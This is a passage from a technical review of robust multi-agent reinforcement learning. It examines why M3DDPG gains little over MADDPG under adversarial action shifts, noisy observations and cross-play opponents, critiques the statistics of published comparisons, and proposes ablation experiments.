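The test can overstate a policy's robustness if the adversary learns badly. For example, a policy may have a flaw that could lower its score by 10 points, while the DDPG adversary finds only one that lowers it by 3. A difference between two frozen policies may likewise arise because one adversary happened to train better than the other. Training several adversaries against each policy and reporting the most damaging one would reduce this problem.

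Sun and colleagues ran a similar test in predator-prey with three seeds. They froze the prey and trained new predators against them with MADDPG. The ROMAX prey kept the highest return, while the M3DDPG and MADDPG prey performed similarly to each other. These results also appear only as curves.

The two papers froze opposite sides in their predator-prey tests of M3DDPG. In 2019, three frozen predators faced a new prey that learned to escape, and in 2021, one frozen prey faced three new predators that learned to catch it. Their seemingly conflicting results could both hold if M3DDPG helps predators but does little for prey. Sun and colleagues didn't repeat the 2019 version, so the evidence for an advantage for M3DDPG predators still rests on the original curves.

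The evidence for ROMAX's advantage against this kind of opponent comes from one side of one task. Both methods did less well in the 2023 comparison in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*.

### Small shifts in a predator team's actions

In October 2025, Guo and colleagues attacked a team of three predators chasing one prey. All the learning agents were predators, so every other agent in M3DDPG's objective was a teammate. The researchers used their own shared-critic version of M3DDPG, which shifts all the agents' actions together.

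The perturbation settings for training and for the attack are not directly comparable. In training, 0.001 multiplies the critic's raw gradient, while in the attack, each component of an action can change by up to 0.05. A predator's action has two components, so the action can change by a Euclidean distance of up to about 0.071.

A training shift would be that long only if the critic's gradient with respect to one predator's action had a length of about 71. The team earned about 136 points per episode. If episodes last the usual 25 steps, that is about 5.5 points per step, which gives a critic value of around 36 at the discount factor of 0.85. With a gradient of 71, changing one predator's action by a quarter of its range could change the value by about 35, or nearly all of it. Few situations are likely to be that sensitive, so the shifts in training were probably much smaller than those in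 the attack.

Guo and colleagues attacked one, two or three predators at a time. The action-only attack shifts just the predators' actions. The joint attack first alters their observations by up to 0.02 per component, then shifts the actions that result. The scores are average team rewards per episode:

| Predators attacked | MADDPG, action-only | M3DDPG, action-only | MADDPG, joint | M3DDPG, joint |
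|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134.59 | 136.30 | 134.59 | 136.30 |
| One | 130.08 | 132.94 | 131.04 | 131.06 |
| Two | 128.85 | 133.14 | 128.50 | 127.76 |
| Three | 129.74 | 129.45 | 127.26 | 127.37 |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.4, as estimated earlier, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2. Only one of the six comparisons under attack shows a difference at least twice that large. When the action-only attack hit two predators, the M3DDPG team scored 4.3 points more than the MADDPG team. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one gap that large by chance about one time in six, and this gap disappeared when the attack hit all three predators.

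The random control also suggests how noisy the results are. When one M3DDPG predator's actions were shifted at random by the same amount, the team's average rose to 138.81, higher than with no attack.

Guo and colleagues argue from the joint attack that a well-defended team may be *more* vulnerable, because better training gives the attacker more accurate gradients to follow. When all three predators were attacked, the M3DDPG team lost 6.55% of its reward (8.9 points) and the MADDPG team lost 5.44% (7.3 points). The difference of 1.6 points is well below its standard error of about 2.8, so this comparison doesn't support their argument either.

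Like M3DDPG, two defences designed for attacks on observations did worse under the joint attack in Guo and colleagues' tests. PAAD trains agents on observations altered to push them towards harmful actions chosen by a separate network, and ATLA trains them against an adversary that learns to alter their observations. With three predators under attack, both teams' scores fell by about 7%, from 140.36 to 130.69 for PAAD and from 122.34 to 113.83 for ATLA.

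Guo and colleagues kept only defended models that, without an attack, scored about as well as the undefended ones or better, so M3DDPG's slightly higher score in that condition is not evidence that it improves normal performance. The five random seeds seem to vary the test episodes but not the training, which leaves differences between training runs unmeasured.

The attack may also be far from the worst case. Its loss function gives the critic's value a weight of 0.01 and the distance from the original action a weight of 0.99, so it mainly favours large changes in behaviour. An attack that searched harder for damaging combinations might reveal a difference between the two teams. The published results do not show that M3DDPG helps against small action shifts in these environments, and the experiment did not include ROMAX.

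### Wind, changed speeds and noisy observations

Some studies changed the agents' surroundings, which also changes how their partners behave. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, Wang and Wu (2019) compared M3DDPG and MADDPG with their own method, which trains several policies per agent and learns to choose between them during an episode. They used the released M3DDPG code on larger versions of keep-away and predator-prey, and on cooperative navigation, where a team must cover a set of landmarks.

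Each task had three scenarios. In keep-away and cooperative navigation, these were no wind, wind from one direction, and wind from another. In predator-prey, the scenarios differed in the agents' top speeds and accelerations. Wang and Wu tested the trained policies for 10,000 episodes per environment without telling the agents which scenario they were in.

M3DDPG did worst of the three methods in cooperative navigation. Wang and Wu attribute this to its assumption that all other agents are hostile, which is false in a team. They consider M3DDPG useful in very competitive tasks but too pessimistic in cooperative or mixed ones.

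The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that assumption, because Wang and Wu also changed M3DDPG's training objective. MADDPG trained on an even mixture of the three scenarios, while M3DDPG trained for the worst scenario as well as the worst actions. Preparing for the worst wind could lower M3DDPG's average score even if its treatment of teammates did no harm. The scores are again normalized bars, so the size of the loss is unknown. The result also provides little evidence about new teammates, since the experiment changed the wind and didn't mix teammates from different methods.

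They write that M3DDPG works better than MADDPG in predator-prey because the task is more competitive. But they also report that their own method performed better against M3DDPG than against MADDPG, which would make M3DDPG the weaker opponent. They didn't pair M3DDPG with MADDPG, so the results don't show which was stronger.

In predator-prey, M3DDPG scored slightly higher than the adaptive method in only one scenario, the one with the greatest accelerations, and MADDPG did so in only one other. Wang and Wu conclude that M3DDPG and MADDPG had each learned a single policy that suited one scenario. Training M3DDPG for the worst scenario may have made it specialize in that scenario.

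Results were more favourable in tests with noisy observations. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), Bukharin and colleagues trained MADDPG, M3DDPG and ERNIE without noise, then tested them with increasing amounts of noise in the agents' observations. The tasks were cooperative navigation, predator-prey, tag and cooperative communication, with five runs per method.

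ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG in every setting. M3DDPG also gave some protection against the noise, which surprised Bukharin and colleagues because it trains only against harmful actions. The protection may arise because an agent with a noisy observation chooses a slightly different action, so its partners face changes similar to those M3DDPG simulates.

In a further cooperative navigation test with varying numbers of agents, ERNIE earned more reward than M3DDPG, and its reward fell more slowly as noise increased. Bukharin and colleagues present these comparisons as curves, and the comparisons involve noise rather than hostile partners. They left M3DDPG out of their traffic-light test of malicious actions, which is the test closest to M3DDPG's purpose.

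Deliberate attacks on observations are harder to handle than noise. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) give every agent its own adversary, which knows the true state and shows the agent a false one from a limited set of similar states. In their example, agents have to cover different landmarks, but the false observations send them in the wrong direction and leave one landmark uncovered.

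Han and colleagues argue that methods such as M3DDPG don't apply to this problem because they prepare an agent for changes in its partners' policies but assume its observations are accurate. Their algorithm, RMA3C, trains the agents and their adversaries against each other, and they report that it outperforms existing methods under such attacks. M3DDPG's resistance to noise in the 2023 experiments is consistent with their argument, since a method can tolerate noisy observations and still fail when an adversary picks the most misleading ones.

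## Explanations for the modest gains

No published experiment isolates why M3DDPG has little or no advantage over MADDPG in so many of these tests. Several causes are plausible, and they could all operate at once. Part of each mechanism is well established, but its effect on the scores is an inference.

| Candidate cause | Demonstrated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Small physical effect | A one-step shift of 0.1 displaces an agent by about 1% of the arena's width | That this limits what agents learn |
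| Unchanged policy gradient | A shift within one linear piece of a ReLU critic leaves the actor's slope as it was | How often this happens in trained critics |
| Mismatch between training and test | A new opponent's actions can differ from the old one's by 20 times the radius | That this explains the weak results |
| Noise in the baseline | MADDPG withstands disturbed actions better than two other algorithms | That exploration noise is the reason |
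| Critic error | A critic with nearly correct values can still have a gradient that points the wrong way | That poor gradients weaken training |
| Tuning | Ordinary settings strongly affect robustness in other environments | That M3DDPG's step size was badly chosen |

### A shift of 0.1 barely moves an agent

In OpenAI's particle-environment code, an action sets a force, which changes an agent's velocity and only then its position. Every agent has a mass of 1, so one time step works as follows:

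$$v_{t+1} = 0.75\,v_t + 0.1\,F_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,v_{t+1}$$

Damping removes a quarter of the velocity at each step. The force F is five times the action in keep-away and physical deception, three times the action for predators, and four times the action for prey.

With a factor of five, a shift of 0.1 changes the force by 0.5, the velocity by 0.05 and the position by 0.005 within that step. The extra velocity then dies away, leaving the agent 0.005/(1 − 0.75) = 0.02 units from where it would have been. If the same shift continues for n steps, the displacement is

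$$0.02\,\big[n - 3\,(1 - 0.75^n)\big]$$

which is 0.44 units over a 25-step episode.

| Agent | One step | One step, after coasting | All 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away and physical deception | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.44 |
| Prey | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.35 |
| Predator | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.26 |

Agents start at random positions in a square 2 units wide. A single shift moves an agent by at most 1% of that width, and a sustained shift moves it by up to 22%. If actions are weights on five options, the force depends on the difference between the weights for opposite directions. A shift of length 0.1 can then change that difference by 0.14, which raises every distance in the table by 41%. If each weight can change by 0.1 separately, the distances are double those in the table.

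These figures leave out the agents' speed limits and any correction by their policies. A predator or prey already at top speed and pushing with full force doesn't slow down if its push falls by 0.1. Correction matters even more. If a teammate pushes towards its landmark in proportion to its distance, reaching full force one unit away, a constant shift of 0.1 leaves it resting 0.1 units from the landmark instead of drifting steadily away.

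Whether this is small depends on the reward. In physical deception, moving the teammate nearest the target can lower the team's reward by at most the distance moved. One uncorrected shift therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.02 per step. A sustained shift lowers it by up to 0.21 per step on average, a large share of the 0.482 that the MADDPG team received against its own adversary. In predator-prey, a catch happens when the agents' centres are less than 0.125 units apart, so a single shift can change whether a catch happens only when they are already very close to that distance. However, each catch gives 10 points.

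The same physics may help explain why the attack by Guo and colleagues reduced the predators' reward by only a few percent. If their version of the task kept these force settings, shifting each component of a predator's action by 0.05 at every step would move the predator at most 0.13 units along each axis in 25 steps, which is about the catching distance.

But small movements can't explain the results in covert communication, where nobody moves. The code passes each message through unchanged, so a shift of 0.1 takes full effect at once. Suppose Eve can't tell which of two messages Alice sent and guesses halfway between them. Her squared error is 0.5. Moving her guess 0.1 towards the truth reduces it to 0.37, which lowers Alice and Bob's reward for that step by about a quarter. If physical inertia were the main limit on M3DDPG, its advantage should be larger in this task than in the others,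 but we can't make that comparison from the rescaled scores that Li and colleagues published.

A direct test would be to make agents hold each action for several steps. A shift of 0.1 held for five steps eventually displaces an agent by 0.1 units instead of 0.02. If the shifts' small physical effect is what limits the gains, M3DDPG's lead over a MADDPG baseline trained in the same modified game should grow with the holding time.

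### Shifts that don't change the policy gradient

A perturbation can lower the critic's value without teaching the actor anything. The actor follows the critic's slope with respect to the learner's own action a. To first order, shifting the others' joint action b by δ changes that slope by

$$\nabla_a Q(a, b + \delta) - \nabla_a Q(a, b) \approx \frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a\, \partial b}\,\delta$$

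If the learner's value is the sum of one term that depends only on its own action a and another that depends only on the other agents' actions b, the mixed second derivative with respect to a and b is zero. The other agents can then lower the learner's value without changing its best action. Two agents covering separate landmarks are close to this case as long as they don't interfere with each other.

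ReLU critics add a further problem because they are piecewise linear. The second derivative is zero within each piece, so M3DDPG's actor update equals MADDPG's for any sample whose shift doesn't cross a boundary between pieces. A batch of 1,024 samples will usually contain some that do cross, and their average can approximate the curvature of the underlying values, but fewer samples cross when the shift is smaller.

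The shift still affects learning through the critic's target. To first order, it lowers the target by the discount factor times the radius times the length of the critic's gradient at the next state. The learner therefore learns to prefer situations in which its return depends less on the others' exact actions. This effect is indirect, and it disappears where the reduction is about the same in every state the learner could reach.

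Logging the angle between the actor gradients with and without the perturbation would show how often the two updates differ. Two more training runs could test the perturbation's two uses separately, one perturbing actions only in the critic's target and the other only in the actor update. If the second run performs like MADDPG, the perturbation in the actor update has little effect on performance.

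### Training on small shifts, testing on new policies

M3DDPG prepares an agent for small changes in other agents' usual actions at each step, but cross-play opponents and disruptive adversaries follow different policies throughout the episode.

If an opponent in keep-away pushes fully right where the training opponent pushed fully left, their positions are about 1.1 units apart after five steps, more than half the width of the starting area. Shifting the action by 0.1 for the same five steps moves the opponent only about 0.05 units. Against the new opponent, the learner has to act in states it may never have encountered, because the imagined adversary never acts in the simulator.

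*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* offers some related evidence. It tested trained teams against 13 kinds of disturbance to their observations, actions or surroundings. Performance under one kind of disturbance predicted performance under another less well when the two affected different things, such as observations and actions, or when one affected every agent and the other affected only one.

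The study uses this to explain why M3DDPG agents trained for small shifts to all agents fail against a large disturbance to one. That explanation goes beyond its data, because the correlations come from the ordinary algorithms MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, not from agents trained with M3DDPG. The disturbances also had a strength of 0.1 when they affected every agent and 0.2 when they affected only one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of agents from that of the disturbance's size.

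The statistical evidence for that comparison may also be weaker than it looks. The reported test, F(1, 142) = 4.36, implies 144 observations, which is the number of cells in a full 12-by-12 correlation grid. Such a grid contains every pair twice, plus each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself. If the test used all 144 cells, the duplicates make the result look more significant than it is, and the self-correlations inflate the difference.

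ROMAX's results are evidence that mismatch is not the whole explanation. The method's maximum radius is also 0.1, yet its agents did much better than M3DDPG's against several kinds of unfamiliar opponent. Either training against small shifts can help against quite different policies, or ROMAX's advantage comes from something other than the perturbations it allows.

One way to measure the mismatch is to change the opponent gradually. If $b_{\text{old}}$ is the training opponent's action and $b_{\text{new}}$ the new opponent's, an experimenter could execute

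$$b = (1-\rho)\, b_{\text{old}} + \rho\, b_{\text{new}}$$

and raise ρ from 0 to 1. If mismatch is the cause, M3DDPG should beat MADDPG at small values of ρ and lose its lead at larger ones. The study's measure of resilience suggests a second test. It puts agents in the state that a disturbance has produced, removes the disturbance and measures how well they do from there. Starting from states that a new opponent reached but continuing with the old one would show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar *states* and how much from unfamiliar *actions*.

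### The baseline already trains with noise

MADDPG's actor update uses stored actions that include exploration noise, so its agents already train with partners whose actions vary slightly. This could leave less for M3DDPG's perturbations to add.

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, MADDPG handled disturbed actions better than MAPPO and HAPPO, which handled disturbed observations better. The study attributes MADDPG's advantage to its exploration noise, which continues throughout training, whereas MAPPO and HAPPO policies become more deterministic as they converge. But when the study varied this noise from 0.001 to 1, the effect of more noise depended on the task. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

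Random noise also protects differently than a worst-case shift does. Zero-mean noise has no first-order effect on the critic's average value, because helpful and harmful shifts cancel out. It does provide data about nearby actions, which makes the critic more reliable there.

Training both methods at several noise levels would test this explanation. M3DDPG's advantage should be largest when there is little noise, as long as both methods still explore enough to learn the task.

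### Errors in the critic

The critic's gradient determines the harmful direction, so M3DDPG may train agents against the wrong perturbations if the critic is inaccurate. Guo and colleagues do not rely on Q-values alone in their attack because an imperfectly trained critic has poor gradients. They also reward the attack for moving actions away from the original ones. They report that this combination worked better than either part alone, so the critic's gradient was still useful.

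Their theory assumes that the critic is accurate to within a fixed error for *every* state and joint action. This is a strong assumption for actions that rarely occur in the replay buffer. Even where it holds, it says little about gradients. Suppose the true value is 0.5b and the critic has learned

$$\hat Q(b) = 0.5\,b + 0.01 \sin(100\,b)$$

The critic's error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is 0.5 + cos(100b), which is negative for a third of the values of b. From one of those values, a fixed-length step of 0.1 moves the partner the wrong way and raises the true value by 0.05. A trained critic is unlikely to be this jagged, but a small error in its values doesn't guarantee a usable gradient.

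An exact search would be less fragile. If the critic's error is at most e everywhere in the ball, the action that minimizes the critic has a true value within 2e of the true minimum. But a small perturbation does little harm. In the earlier worked target, the critic's value was 5 and a shift of 0.1 lowered it by 0.05. An error of 0.025, or half a percent of the critic's value, is enough to remove the guarantee that the chosen action does any harm.

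Exploration noise affects how unfamiliar the shifted actions are. With a standard deviation of 0.1, noise moves one partner at least 0.1 in a given direction about 16% of the time, so the buffer has many examples. It moves three partners that far at once, each in its own harmful direction, in only 0.4% of samples, or about four in a batch of 1,024. Critic error is therefore a more convincing explanation for games with many agents than for keep-away, which has two.

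The October 2025 study found that using a higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor improved normal performance, robustness and resilience. This fits the idea that critics are often poorly trained, but the ordinary algorithms in the study don't use the critic to generate perturbations, so the benefit could simply come from better policy updates.

A cleaner test would be easy to run in the simulator. OpenAI's code adds no random noise to movements by default, so with deterministic policies, two episodes from the same state differ only if an experimenter changes something. An experimenter could apply the shift computed from the critic at one step, let all agents act normally afterward, and compare the actual drop in return with the predicted drop. Random shifts of the same length would provide a baseline. This works directly for an ordinary MADDPG critic. An M3DDPG critic's estimate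 already includes harmful shifts at later steps, so the test would have to apply one at each of those steps too.

If the proposed shifts do no more real harm than random ones, better search on the same critic is unlikely to help much.

### Tuning

Li et al. and Sun et al. both report trouble with M3DDPG's step size. Sun et al. suspect that this trouble explains the method's weak results in their experiments and conclude that a step size tuned for one task doesn't carry over to another.

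The experiments don't establish that a badly chosen step size caused the poor scores, because the paper reports neither the step size used nor results for any other value. The scores would look the same if the method didn't help. A sweep over step sizes, with scores for each task, would distinguish the two explanations. Tuning is the problem if some value gives a clear advantage in each task, and not otherwise.

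*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives much larger-scale evidence that training settings matter. It varied 15 ordinary settings, such as the activation function, discount factor and learning rates, without changing the algorithms to make them robust. Using the best settings for each task raised normal performance by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%.

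The 82,620 experiments cover every combination of 5 random seeds, 27 test conditions, 18 tasks and 34 versions of the settings. This implies about 3,060 trained models, each tested 27 times. Six tasks involve robotic hands, six involve groups of quadrotors, three involve traffic control and three involve voltage control in power grids. Particle environments appear only in side checks of a few choices, where two techniques that had hurt performance in the main tasks made little difference.

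The 34.78% figure also doesn't separate robustness from general improvement at the task, because the study defines robustness as the return that agents earn under a disturbance. Suppose agents with default settings earn 100 normally and 60 under a disturbance. With the average gains, they would earn about 153 and 81, so the share of their normal return that they keep under the disturbance would fall from 60% to 53%. The published averages don't show whether this happened in any particular task, since each is a trimmed mean across tasks.

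The comparison also favours the tuned agents. The study chose the best settings by combining the same three scores it reports: normal performance, robustness and resilience. Early stopping, one of the options, also saves the version of a model that scores highest on that combination. The default settings were the same for every task and algorithm, so part of the gain may come from weak defaults. Testing the selected settings on new seeds and disturbances would give a fairer estimate.

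The robust method ERNIE had an average robustness gain of 65.83% when it used the settings the study had selected for the ordinary algorithms instead of its defaults. The study didn't run a separate search for ERNIE. The gain shows that ERNIE's robustness can vary greatly with its settings, but it doesn't measure how much ERNIE's penalty adds to a well-tuned ordinary algorithm.

In half of the study's 18 tasks, the settings affected results more than the choice among the three algorithms did. This is a serious problem for comparisons between M3DDPG and MADDPG, even though the study's percentages don't transfer to particle environments. Some of its recommendations also differ from common practice in this family. It favours Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, over ReLU, and a higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor. Sun and colleagues, for example, assume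 ReLU critics and list a single learning rate of 0.01.

A fair comparison would tune each method with the same number of runs against one group of opponents, then retrain it with new seeds and test it against another group. If M3DDPG's results improve relative to MADDPG's under these conditions, poor tuning was hiding an advantage.

### What ROMAX's larger gains can tell

ROMAX replaced the inner minimization and did much better in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which is the best evidence that this step matters. If only critic error or small physical effects limited the gains, a better search on the same kind of critic should have made little difference.

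But ROMAX also centres its actor's perturbations on current actions instead of stored ones, mixes the ordinary critic into both updates and follows the gradient of the bound itself. Sun and colleagues report no test that changes these parts one at a time.

The mixing weight κ is an especially awkward confound because it acts much like a smaller radius. If the critic is linear within the ball, with gradient g, the mixed value is

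$$(1-\kappa)\,Q + \kappa\,\big(Q - \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert\big) = Q - \kappa\,\varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert$$

With a radius of 0.1 and κ = 0.5, the learner therefore faces the same reduction as under a full worst-case step of 0.05. Sun and colleagues don't report κ, so ROMAX may have done better because its objective was milder than M3DDPG's. That would be consistent with teams becoming too cautious when the radius is too large.

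A loose bound has the opposite effect, because when it lies below the true minimum, the learner trains against a stronger adversary than the radius allows. ROMAX's gains could then reflect a larger reduction in the critic's value rather than a more accurate one. The two effects may partly cancel, but nobody can calculate which was larger without κ or the relaxation gap.

The following variants of M3DDPG would separate the main possibilities:

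| Change to M3DDPG | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Shift the others' current actions in the actor update | Stored actions were too far out of date |
| Mix in the ordinary critic with weight 1 − κ | The original objective was too pessimistic |
| Search the same ball with many gradient steps and random starts | The single step missed important threats |
| Choose the step size so that the average reduction matches ROMAX's | The size of the reduction matters more than its accuracy |

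The third variant tests the inner minimization most directly. It should use the same ball and κ as a matching single-step version, so the two differ only in how well they search. In keep-away, which has only one other agent, a fine grid of actions could replace the gradient search and come very close to the critic's true minimum. If training with this near-exact search produces agents that do no better against new opponents than training with one gradient step, ROMAX's advantage must come mainly from its other changes.
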